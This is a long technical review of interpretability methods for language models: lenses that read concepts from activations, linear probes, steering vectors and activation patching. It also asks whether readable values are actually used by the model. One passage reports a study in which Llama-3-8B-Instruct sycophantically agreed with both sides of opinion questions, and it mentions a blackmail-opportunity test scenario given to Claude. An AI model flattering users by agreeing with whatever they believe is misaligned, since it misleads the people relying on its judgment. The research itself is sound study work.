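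Nanda repeated several of these tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with mixed results. The J-lens worked on other languages and on misspellings. On two-step questions, swapping the answer's direction always worked better than swapping the intermediate value's direction. Nanda attributes this to the questions being so easy that the model may not have needed two steps. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is weaker than Anthropic's models. The clearest results still come from Anthropic's models, which outsiders can't inspect in this way.

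### Why a regression shows the answer

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the remaining layers with one simple map, but the tuned lens shows "red" where the J-lens shows "Mars". Nanda's explanation is that the two maps measure different things. The tuned lens uses a regression, which estimates what the final layer usually contains when the model represents a concept such as basketball, including everything that later layers work out from it. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures how the final layer would change if the model represented basketball very slightly more strongly. Such a small change mostly passes through the later layers without setting off new computations.

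Suppose, for example, that *s* is the strength of "spider" at some layer and is either 0 or 1. Later layers leave "spider" in the stream, and they add "eight" with a strength of 3 only if *s* is above a threshold of about 0.5. When *s* is 1, the final vector contains "spider" with strength 1 and "eight" with strength 3, so the model outputs "8".

A regression that predicts the final strengths from *s* gives slopes of 1 for "spider" and 3 for "eight", so it ranks "eight" first, even at a layer where the model has not computed "eight" yet. The derivatives, by contrast, are 1 and 0, so the lens shows "spider". Changing *s* from 1 to 1.01 raises "spider" by 0.01 and leaves "eight" unchanged, because *s* is far from the threshold.

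The difference depends on *s* jumping between two values. If *s* followed a bell curve instead, some texts would fall near the threshold, and the slope of the regression would equal the average derivative by Stein's lemma. The derivative would also show "eight" if later layers responded in proportion to *s*. Averaging over prompts reduces this risk somewhat, because a mention of spiders is rarely followed by a question about their legs. Still, the J-lens isn't guaranteed to show an intermediate and not its consequences.

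Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix *A* is almost the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output comes from *b*, which is the same for every text. The tuned lens predicts better at these depths mainly because *b* encodes which tokens are common.

### From noise to concepts to the next word

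Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of each model from 0 to 100, so that layer 50 is halfway through. Up to about layer 38, the J-lens's lists are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain words for concepts related to the task, and the same concept often stays at the top over several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, which the paper calls *motor layers*, the lists show the next token instead.

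In one test, Claude had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first for many layers, then ranked the rest of the word first in the final layers. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in one pass. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens list around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only near the end.

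The J-lens directions also move towards the output directions in later layers. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, a word's J-lens vector is nearly perpendicular to its row in the unembedding. Their cosine climbs to about 0.7 between layers 38 and 58 and is close to 1 by the last layers. The cosines that Zahedi and colleagues measured in Gemma-3-4B rose later, so this convergence may happen at quite different points in different models. In Sonnet it happens well before the motor layers, which helps explain why the plain logit lens works on intermediates at all.

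The boundary between the middle layers and the motor layers is approximate. Gurnee and colleagues placed it by looking at several statistics, including how often the J-lens's top words match the model's next token. They call this judgment "somewhat post-hoc" and say they have no principled definition of what separates the two kinds of representation. The next token sometimes appears in the middle layers too. Nanda found four or five overlapping bands in Qwen, whereas the paper describes three.

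This missing definition is a problem for intermediate results. In the Dallas prompt, "Texas" at the final token behaved like a word that Gemma-3-4B was about to output, but it became readable there about two thirds of the way through the model, well inside the middle region by Sonnet's boundaries. The layer at which a concept appears is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is preparing to output it or computing with it.

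### Now or later

The J-lens modifies the logit lens by correcting for how directions change between layers and by counting effects on later tokens as well as on the next one. After "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up soon.

Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens to the later tokens. In Nanda's reading of the paper's appendix, J-lens variants that count only the current position are just slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediates. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same set of variants as "fairly consistent" with each other. Both descriptions could be right for two-step questions and evoked concepts, where the J-lens's lead is so small that a slight difference between variants could account for most of it. They are harder to reconcile on the other four sets, where the lead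 is large.

The comparison isn't entirely clean either, because the current-position variant also blocks the influence of attention to other positions. In addition, the score counts an intermediate as found if it appears at any layer. Many intermediates are still in the residual stream in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so an advantage in earlier layers barely affects the score. According to Nanda, the researchers do see an advantage in those earlier layers, even for the variants that ignore later tokens.

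Knowing which change matters more would help show whether models have one encoding or two. If the main gain came from correcting the directions, the logit lens's failures would be compatible with a single encoding that drifts from layer to layer. If it came from including effects on later tokens, a value would have to affect later positions through one direction and the output at its own position through another. Models would then at least partly separate the words they are about to output from the values they keep available. Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer that does this, but GPT-2 showed little sign of it on ordinary text.

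The definition above takes the derivative up to the final layer, but for Sonnet 4.5 Gurnee and colleagues stop one layer earlier and then apply the unembedding as usual. They do this because including the last layer sometimes made the lists noisier. They suspect that the last layer mostly fine-tunes next-token probabilities and contains less meaning. The effect was small, but it suggests that targeting the exact form of the output is not the best way to find intermediates. The second-to-last layer is itself a motor layer, so an even earlier target might work better, provided the unembedding can still decode it.

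They also tried holding attention patterns fixed while computing the derivative. A nudge could then change the content that attention heads move between positions, but not which positions they attend to. This could increase the effect of removing the resulting directions, so much of a J-lens vector's importance seems to come from that content.

### Concepts without a token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens. While Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed only "black" and "ext", the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". For photosynthesis, the closest token it showed was "phot". Even a correct list of single words doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be at the top without any indication of which is a property of which.

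A model's vocabulary can affect what the J-lens shows. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens. Nanda and two collaborators found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to identify a sentence as a pun, although the researchers call this result preliminary. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar states that no single token expresses.

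To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position. They then subtracted the average for all words and multiplied the result by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, with a small correction for stability. This is the same formula as for the best linear probe in the three-axis example, and it gives the direction that best separates activations just before the model outputs the word from those just before it outputs another.

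On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens found fewer of the intermediate answers as their length increased from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The two lenses performed similarly on single-token intermediate answers. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". After the researchers swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, it answered "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not have this effect.

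The Beethoven template comes entirely from moments when the model was about to write "Beethoven". It also works as an input when the model looks up nationality, which is fairly direct evidence that the two uses share an encoding. But a passage that leads up to "Beethoven" is likely to put other facts about him into the activations. If "German" is among them, the swap could have inserted part of the answer along with the name.

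The template lens shares some of the tuned lens's weaknesses because it also relies on correlations with the output. It sometimes shows the answer too early, and a few words appear in its lists regardless of the text. It also needs a vocabulary chosen in advance. Gurnee and colleagues went further with an *oracle lens*, training one model to propose whole phrases and another to turn these into directions. At a line of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. Its phrases accounted for about 31 percent of the variance in activations, after rescaling by the covariance.

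### A failed replication on GPT-2

The LessWrong post *J-Lens* (2026) tested the J-lens on two small versions of GPT-2 and found it worse than the logit lens almost everywhere. The main test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model eventually output. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 layers of the 355-million-parameter one. In the smaller model's early layers, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens never ranked it worse than about 43rd.

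The implementation seems sound. With *J* set to the identity, it gave exactly the same results as the logit lens, and its derivatives matched the effects of actual small changes. Using 150 passages instead of 30 to compute *J* made little difference. Ignoring the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the J-lens's ranks in early layers by a factor of about 20, but it still did worse at every layer. One variant, which kept only the largest one percent of *J*'s entries, did better at seven layers. However, it produced only nine different top words across all the prompts, mostly commas and other filler, which score well because they are common.

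This next-token result agrees with the original paper, where the J-lens was also the worst of the three in much larger models. The post's second test is more troubling, because the logit lens did best again on the next five tokens after the current one, where the J-lens should have an advantage. But this test scored each lens by the probability it assigned to those tokens, which penalizes badly calibrated lenses. Nobody calibrated the J-lens, and it averages over all later tokens in a passage, not just five.

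GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues had noted. Wu and colleagues found that a model of this size computes little for the benefit of later tokens. If that is right, GPT-2 may contain few of the values that the J-lens was designed to show. The experiment showed that the J-lens is not a good predictor of GPT-2's output, but it did not test whether the J-lens recovers unstated intermediate values that GPT-2 computes with.

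### Are the early layers really empty?

The noise in the first third of a model could mean that the model has no nameable concepts there yet, or that the J-lens can't read them. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but they found a change at the same depth without using the lens. They gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which one word was a numerical mixture of two countries' names, and measured which country's activation the activation at that position was closer to. In early layers the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about layer 38 it was nearly always close to that of one country. The way the model represents a country clearly changes there, although a country could already be readable earlier.

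The LessWrong post *R-lens* (2026) provides evidence that much of the noise comes from the J-lens. A derivative that passes backward through dozens of layers accumulates errors, particularly where the network is strongly nonlinear. The R-lens uses the same procedure but simplifies the backward pass. It treats the scaling factor in each normalization and the nonlinear part of each MLP unit's response curve as constants, and it splits the credit evenly between two signals when a block multiplies them together.

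Concepts then appeared much earlier. At the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where it originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 instead of layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" at the top around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest model tested of either architecture, but its advantage grew with model size and was greatest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

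The simplified backward run no longer gives the true effect of a small change, so a clearer list of words isn't enough to show that the R-lens is more faithful to the model. The post therefore also reports a test on 30 two-step questions, in which each lens's directions for the intermediate answer were removed. Removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy the most, except in two smaller models when the edit covered only the first half of the layers. So in most of these models, early layers contain concepts that later steps depend on, in directions that the J-lens misses. Other researchers can check this with the eight pairs of lenses released as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

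### What a blank readout shows

If a lens doesn't show "spider", the activation at that layer and position doesn't point strongly along the direction that the lens assigns to the word. The model may not have computed "spider". Or it may have stored the value at another token, as with "plasma", or in a direction that the lens estimates poorly, as with "Italy" at "Verona". The concept may have no single token, or the value may be in a private channel whose direction has little to do with outputting the word. In the last case, a better estimate of the read-out direction wouldn't help.

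A blank readout is weak evidence unless the same lens reliably finds the concept in comparable prompts. If the lens reliably finds "spider" in similar prompts where swapping the concept changes the answer, the word's absence from the readout of a new prompt is meaningful. Blank readouts are most informative in the final layers, where all three lenses closely match the model's next-token prediction, but there they only show that the model isn't about to say the word.

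Gurnee and colleagues found this ambiguity with small numbers. The J-lens vectors for number words were only weakly active in prompts that required simple facts about those numbers, and swapping them rarely changed the answer. The model might compute with small numbers outside J-space, or it might represent them with directions that don't match the number tokens. The readout looks the same in both cases.

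## Trained probes, and whether the directions they find control behaviour

A researcher who already knows what value to look for can train a probe to find it from labelled examples. Unlike a lens, a probe doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so it could in principle find "spider" in a private channel that no lens covers. But probes also find many values that the model never uses, so a successful probe doesn't show that its direction affects the model's behaviour.

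### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a text is about an animal. The researcher collects texts about animals and texts about other things, runs the model on all of them, and saves the activation *h* at one layer and position for each text. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe consists of a vector *w* and a number *b*, and turns each activation into a probability

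*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w · h* + *b*))).

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *y* is 1 for animal texts and 0 for the others. This loss is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. A common score is the AUC, the probability that a random animal text scores higher than a random non-animal text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For a numerical variable, the probe is an ordinary regression, and the usual score is R², the share of the variable's variance that the predictions explain.

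A simpler method, which needs no training, subtracts the average activation of the other texts from the average activation of the animal texts. This *difference in means* can point in quite a different direction from the trained probe. As in the three-axis example, the trained probe gives more weight to directions with little noise, whether or not the model uses them.

### Why high accuracy does not show use

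A large enough probe might compute the variable by itself. For example, it might work out the animal in a text from the words it finds in the activations, even if the model had not. Researchers usually keep probes simple for this reason, according to *Pareto Probing* (2020). Another safeguard is a control task, which keeps the inputs but gives them random labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) lists it among the components of a probing study. The probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones is its *selectivity*. A probe that scores 90 percent on real labels and 85 percent on random ones has probably just memorized its examples.

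Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence, with models trained on tasks that didn't. Probes found the property about equally well in both. They could even recover properties well above chance when those properties were random noise in the training data. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of Google's BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it.

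It is hard to say which intermediate values a model should compute in ordinary language. This is easier in arithmetic, because the intermediate values appear in the formula for the answer.

### A quotient that never reaches the answer

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to extract digits. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a position *D*, the model has to output the digit at position *D* when *N* is written in base *B*. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the answer is 15 for *D* = 0 and *D* = 1, and 0 for *D* = 2. The general formula, ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*, suggests computing *B*^*D*, dividing *N* by it, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by *B*. Three ten-layer models averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data.

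Linear probes decoded every step of the formula. At the position of the digit *D*, they recovered *B*^*D* with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient *N*/*B*^*D* with an R² of 0.96. They decoded the final answer best at the output positions, in the last layer. A regression on the raw values of *N*, *B* and *D* reached an R² of only 0.25 for *B*^*D* and 0.50 for the quotient, so simple correlations with the inputs don't fully explain the probes' accuracy. The model seems to work through the formula.

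Untrained networks of the same design already cast some doubt on this. Their weights were random, but probes still recovered the intermediate values to a substantial degree, in some cases nearly as well as after training. This can happen because a random network turns its inputs into hundreds of nonlinear combinations, and a regression can approximate many functions with a weighted sum of them. Training closed 98 percent of the remaining gap for *B*^*D*, but at most 33 percent for the quotient.

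Darade and Thorat then tested what the model uses. Only the output positions come after *D* in the prompt, so whatever the model stores at *D* can affect the answer only if the output positions attend to it. Blocking this attention in every layer reduced accuracy to 32 percent. With layers numbered from 0, blocking it in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35 percent. Most of the information that the output positions use from *D* therefore reaches them by layer 3.

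To find out what the output positions read at *D*, the researchers replaced it in all layers with vectors from a second prompt, the donor. If the output positions received a quotient from *D*, a donor with a different *N* should change the answer, because the quotient depends on *N*. Donors with a different *N* never changed the answer, and donors with a different *B* had no effect either. Donors with a different *D* made the model give the donor's answer in 99.84 percent of cases.

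So this position affects the answer only by determining which digit to extract. The test is unusually strong because it doesn't rely on having found the right direction. It replaced everything the output positions could read there, so the answer can't depend on a quotient stored at that position in an encoding the probe missed.

Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention links sufficient for the task. About 20 percent of the candidate links preserved 93.4 percent accuracy. In this circuit, *N*, *B* and *D* travel to the output positions mostly separately and are combined there. The model might still compute a quotient at those positions, because Darade and Thorat did not analyse how the values are combined.

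### Copied, mixed or computed

In natural text, a probe for a computed value can succeed by reading the inputs. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) measured how far traces of the inputs spread. Merin made ten copies of each of a set of school maths questions, differing only in the last digit of one number, and ran them through Ouro-1.4B, a model that can run its stack of layers up to four times. Any difference between the copies' activations later in the prompt must come from that digit, and subtracting the average of the ten isolates its effect. At the last token of the prompt, a probe on these differences identified the digit in 92 to 97 percent of cases, where chance is 10 percent. A standard probe, which is given one prompt at a time, identified it in 15 to 23 percent.

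The difference-based probe did at least as well on a number in an irrelevant sentence, and on a colour word. Every token Merin varied left a trace that the probe could detect. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. Also, a probe that successfully predicts *a* + *b* may be combining separate traces of *a* and *b*.

Merin tries to rule this out in steps. If the activation contains only separate copies of the two inputs, a linear probe on it can't read the sum better than a linear probe given the two digits directly. Any accuracy above that ceiling shows that the model has combined the inputs. But the combination could still be a generic mixture, which would make *a* − *b* as readable as *a* + *b*. Merin therefore wrote each problem in two versions. A child has *a* stickers, either gets *b* more or loses *b*, and then uses *c* of them. If the model computes the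 intermediate number of stickers, the sum should be easier to read from its activations in the first version, and the difference in the second.

Merin read the activation just before the model writes the last digit of its answer, and removed the effects of the inputs and of that digit. The table shows what share of the remaining variance each quantity explained.

| Version of the problem | Sum, *a* + *b* | Difference, *a* − *b* |
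|---|---|---|
| Child gets *b* more | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Child loses *b* | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The quantity that the problem requires leads by 0.002 in one version and 0.007 in the other. The average lead, 0.0045, is a little under two thirds of the average share that the required quantity explains, 0.007. This ratio never exceeded 0.19 in 420 simulated datasets where the activations held only copies and a generic mixture, so something in Ouro's activations does follow the operation.

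This still doesn't show that Ouro computed *a* + *b* on the way to its answer. The answer is *a* + *b* − *c*, so Ouro could have computed that first and then added *c* back to get *a* + *b*. For last digits, both routes give the same function of the inputs, so no probe can distinguish them.

The remaining step tests whether Ouro uses *a* + *b*. Merin replaced the part of the activation that encodes this sum with the corresponding part from a problem with a different sum. Ouro's output changed to the other problem's digit in about 4 percent of pairs. The rate was 0.3 percent for a random part of the activation and 91 percent for the part that encodes the answer. Merin calls the question unresolved, because the effect is above chance but well below the ten-point gain that the protocol requires. The sum might make a small contribution, or Ouro might compute with a version of it outside the directions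 Merin replaced.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the activations, is a more common test of that direction than replacing a value. If later components read the concept along that direction, steering should change what the model does.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran this test for 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept and method, they found a direction from 144 example texts and measured how well it detected the concept in new texts. They then added the direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, on following the instruction, and on fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

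| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detect concepts equally well, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. Some of this gap would appear even if the model encoded each concept in only one way. Training tilts a probe away from the direction in which the model writes a concept, because this reduces the noise in the probe's readings, while the difference in means stays closer to that direction. Park and colleagues showed for the model's output that reading a concept and writing it can require different directions.

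I would not, however, put the whole gap down to noise.

If an important later component read a concept with the same weights as the probe, adding the probe's direction would change that component's input more than adding any other vector of the same length. The probe's very low score therefore suggests that the components that make the model write about a concept mostly read it along other directions.

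### Fake entities and refusals

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions about 50 invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and about 50 real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe at the last token separated invented from real entities with an AUC of 1.000. They tested each example on a probe trained without it, which matters because a linear probe can separate almost any 100 points in 2,304 dimensions. The output of a single attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones, with an AUC of 0.993, so the signal probably doesn't just reflect how odd invented names look. Yet the model made up an answer to about 70 percent of the questions about invented entities.

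The researchers then compared a direction for detecting fake entities with a direction for refusing to answer, both built from rows of the unembedding. The detection direction was the average row for cautious opening words ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") minus the average for confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). The refusal direction was the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Across four models from three families, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

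This number is hard to interpret because the hand-picked word lists overlap. If all the unembedding rows were perpendicular and had length 1, "I" and "The" would each add 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product of the two directions. "It", which counts as cautious in one list and compliant in the other, would subtract 0.05. Dividing the total of 0.05 by the directions' lengths, √0.4 and √0.5, gives a cosine of 0.11. Three shared words are enough to produce roughly the reported value, so the similarity across models may be due more to the lists than to the models.

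A second detection direction, the difference in mean activations between fake and real entities, avoids half of this problem because it comes from activations. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding it made the model refuse less often. Both this direction and the hand-picked one separate fake from real entities almost perfectly, but their cosine with each other was only 0.11. There isn't a single detection direction, so measuring one direction's angle to refusal can't settle the question.

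Steering with the detection direction did have some effect on behaviour. Adding the hand-picked detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 percent. In a smaller test on 20 invented entities, it raised the number of refusals from 12 to 17, while the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it raised them to 16. Galeone and colleagues also tilted the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, steering with this tilted direction raised refusals from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible ones, with one error on 55 real questions. They compared this only with no steering, so it isn't clear how much the tilt contributed.

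For output format, the same direction both predicts and controls what the model writes. When asked for JSON, a data format that begins with a curly bracket, Gemma always wrapped it in the markers that set off code. The direction was the unembedding row for the bracket minus the row for the marker. An activation's position along it showed which format the model was about to use, and adding the direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer. This was to be expected, because those are among the last of the model's 26 layers and the direction by definition raises the bracket's score relative to the marker's.

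Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between a detector and a steering direction doesn't predict whether a behaviour is steerable. When they built the format detector from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the format, just as with fake entities. The format case had seemed aligned only because they had used the same vector as both detector and steering direction. The two cases differ in how well the steering direction works as a detector. For format its AUC is close to 1, but the refusal direction detects fake entities with an AUC of only about 0.7.

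### Two encodings or two variables?

A more basic objection to treating an angle of 83 degrees as evidence of two encodings is that "Norlandia does not exist" and "I am going to refuse" are different variables. A model could recognize an invented country and still describe it in a story, or refuse a question about a real one because the answer would be dangerous. If the model does refuse because the country is invented, some component has to read one variable and write the other, just as a component in the legs prompt reads "spider" and writes "eight". There is no reason to expect "spider" and "eight" to share a direction. Similarly, the cosine between detection and refusal should be low whether the model acts on its detection or ignores it.

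Llama-3.2-1B refused all the questions about invented entities and answered those about real ones, although the cosine between its detection and refusal directions was 0.20. Galeone and colleagues conclude from this near-perpendicular angle that the refusals can't depend on the detection direction. But an MLP unit can read along one direction and write along a perpendicular one, so the refusals could still depend on it. To test whether the model encodes one variable in two ways, one could find the direction that changes its answer to "Does Norlandia exist?" and then check whether the same direction changes its response when asked for Norlandia's capital.

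The objection also applies to a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic. When the prompt asked it to talk like a friend, the model agreed that cats are better than dogs and also that dogs are better than cats. Across such topics it agreed 93 percent of the time. Buchan took the mean layer 8 activation when the model disagreed, subtracted the mean when it agreed, and added the difference to the model's activations. This reduced sycophantic agreement by 89 percent and agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 percent. Before this, the model had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often.

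The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in clearly different subspaces. Their similarity was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same activations. The steering direction nevertheless overlapped with both subspaces almost equally. Buchan describes the distinction as readable but not writable, at least with this method. That goes slightly too far, because the method found a direction for agreement in general and never tried to write the reason for agreeing. The subspaces may also differ because one set of prompts is about tastes and the other about facts. The study does show that a direction can pass the usual test of reducing sycophancy while encoding something broader than its label.

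### The current word and the next word

A similar confusion affects comparisons that seem to concern a single concept. A language model has to represent both the word it has just read and the word it is about to write. The word after "France" is rarely "France", so the model needs different encodings for these two variables even if it encodes each in only one way.

Sparse autoencoders allow the two roles to be compared because each feature has one direction for reading activations and another for reconstructing them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens closest to each feature's contribution to the reconstruction. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most activating tokens that are among those 20. Its *output score* measures how much more the model favours those 20 tokens when the feature is strengthened after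 the prompt "In my experience,". In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and few features scored highly on both.

One of their examples of an input feature is a layer 8 feature that responds to the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had little effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". Arad and colleagues count this as failed steering, because the text becomes repetitive and the feature never influences it meaningfully. But "school" is what a model should write next if it takes the current word to be "primary". The feature therefore seems to work very well as an input to the next computation, even though it works poorly as a way of making the model write about the concept. Similarly, a feature for "contact" produced "lenses".

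The output score is clearly the better guide for steering. In Arad and colleagues' tests on the AxBench concepts, keeping only features with high output scores raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the larger model and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, which are factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare against the original AxBench results instead of their own rerun without the filter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour aren't the best ones for steering it.

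Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, report an even sharper separation between reading and writing. They recorded only the sign of each residual stream coordinate. To find the coordinates for reading a concept, they fed the model single words and kept the coordinates whose sign distinguished the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. For writing, they added up the unembedding rows of the concept's words and took the sign of each coordinate of the sum. A coordinate's importance for reading was almost unrelated to its importance for writing, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11 in four models.

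Here too, reading concerns the word the model has just received and writing concerns the word it will output. The two sets also come from different depths, and directions drift between layers, so a low correlation is expected even for a single variable. Reading coordinates also affect writing, since flipping the signs of a concept's reading coordinates lowered the scores of its words in the output. Forcing them towards the expected signs had no effect, according to Nalagatla and colleagues because the coordinates already had those signs.

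The writing pattern did induce concepts in fluent text 60 to 77 percent of the time. But the researchers added it to the input of the matrix through which attention writes to the residual stream. That matrix transforms the pattern before it reaches the stream, so the success doesn't directly show that the model writes concepts with those coordinates. AxBench has a milder version of this problem, because a text that contains a concept differs slightly from an answer that is about to mention it.

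### Following one variable

The objection doesn't apply to the base-digit study, because its probes and patches both concern the quotient. The patches show that the model doesn't use the quotient at the position where the probes read it best. The objection also doesn't apply to the tests in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, because Merin uses the same labels to find a value and to replace it.

One of these tests revisits a claim by Kudo and colleagues that models compute intermediate results only while writing out their reasoning. The problems have the form *a* = *k* ± *b*, where *b* is itself the sum or difference of two digits. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, a probe read *b* at the end of the prompt with up to 58 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for always guessing the most common value. Merin then replaced the entire activation, in every layer, at all five positions between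 the equation for *b* and the token just before the answer. The replacements came from problems with a different *k* and *b* but the same answer. If the model was using a value of *b* carried in these activations, it should now combine the old *k* with the new *b*. It did so in at most 0.3 percent of pairs. Replacing one of the digits from which the model computes *b* had the predicted effect in 88 to 90 percent.

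When the paired problems had the same *k* but different answers, replacing the activations at the five positions together switched the model to the other problem's answer in about 8 percent of cases. The model might therefore carry a weak version of the answer, or of *b* together with *k*, but it doesn't carry *b* on its own. Because Merin replaced the whole activation, this conclusion doesn't depend on how *b* would have been encoded.

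Merin also found a value that a model computes and uses but never outputs. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", took the 24-dimensional subspace that distinguishes 25 countries, removed the part that reflects the city's name, and replaced the rest with the values from a city in another country. At the city's last token, this made the model name the other country's capital in 79 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent when Merin replaced the whole activation. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 onward, but the same replacement never changed the answer, and replacing the whole activation there didn't change it either, up to layer 20.

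Zahedi and colleagues found the same difference between positions when they swapped states in Gemma-3-4B. Merin's result doesn't show whether the subspace at the city's token would also make the model write the country's name if the prompt required it.

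## Changing an intermediate result and watching the answer

A more direct test checks whether a model uses the same encoding to state a value and to compute with it. An experimenter takes the direction that leads the model to say "spider", edits the activations along it while the model answers a question that doesn't require saying the word, and checks whether the answer changes as the edit implies.

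### From patching to the coordinate swap

Activation patching can't always show which value changed the answer. Suppose we copy an activation from a prompt about an ant's legs into a run on the spider prompt, and the answer changes from "8" to "6". Patching copies the whole activation, which might have encoded "ant", "six" or both.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a narrower version, which replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace. The coordinate swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is narrower still and needs no second prompt. Let *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ be the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" at some layer, and let *V* be the matrix with these two columns. The swap has three steps:

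1. Compute *c* = *V*⁺*h*, where *h* is the activation and *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*. This gives the two coefficients for which *c*ₛ*v*ₛ + *c*ₜ*v*ₜ comes as close as possible to *h*.
2. Exchange the two coefficients. Call the result σ(*c*).
3. Replace *h* with *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*).

Suppose that *v*ₛ = (1, 0, 0), *v*ₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *h* = (2.3, 0.4, 5). The coefficients are 2 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", because 2*v*ₛ + 0.5*v*ₜ = (2.3, 0.4, 0). Exchanging the coefficients changes this part to 0.5*v*ₛ + 2*v*ₜ = (1.7, 1.6, 0), so the new activation is (1.7, 1.6, 5). The third entry, which stands for everything else in the activation, stays the same. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. Plain dot products would give coefficients of 2.3 and 1.7, which count the overlap twice.

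The swap also makes "ant" as strong as "spider" was, so the experimenter doesn't have to search for a steering strength that works. In the legs prompt, Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position.

### How often the answer follows

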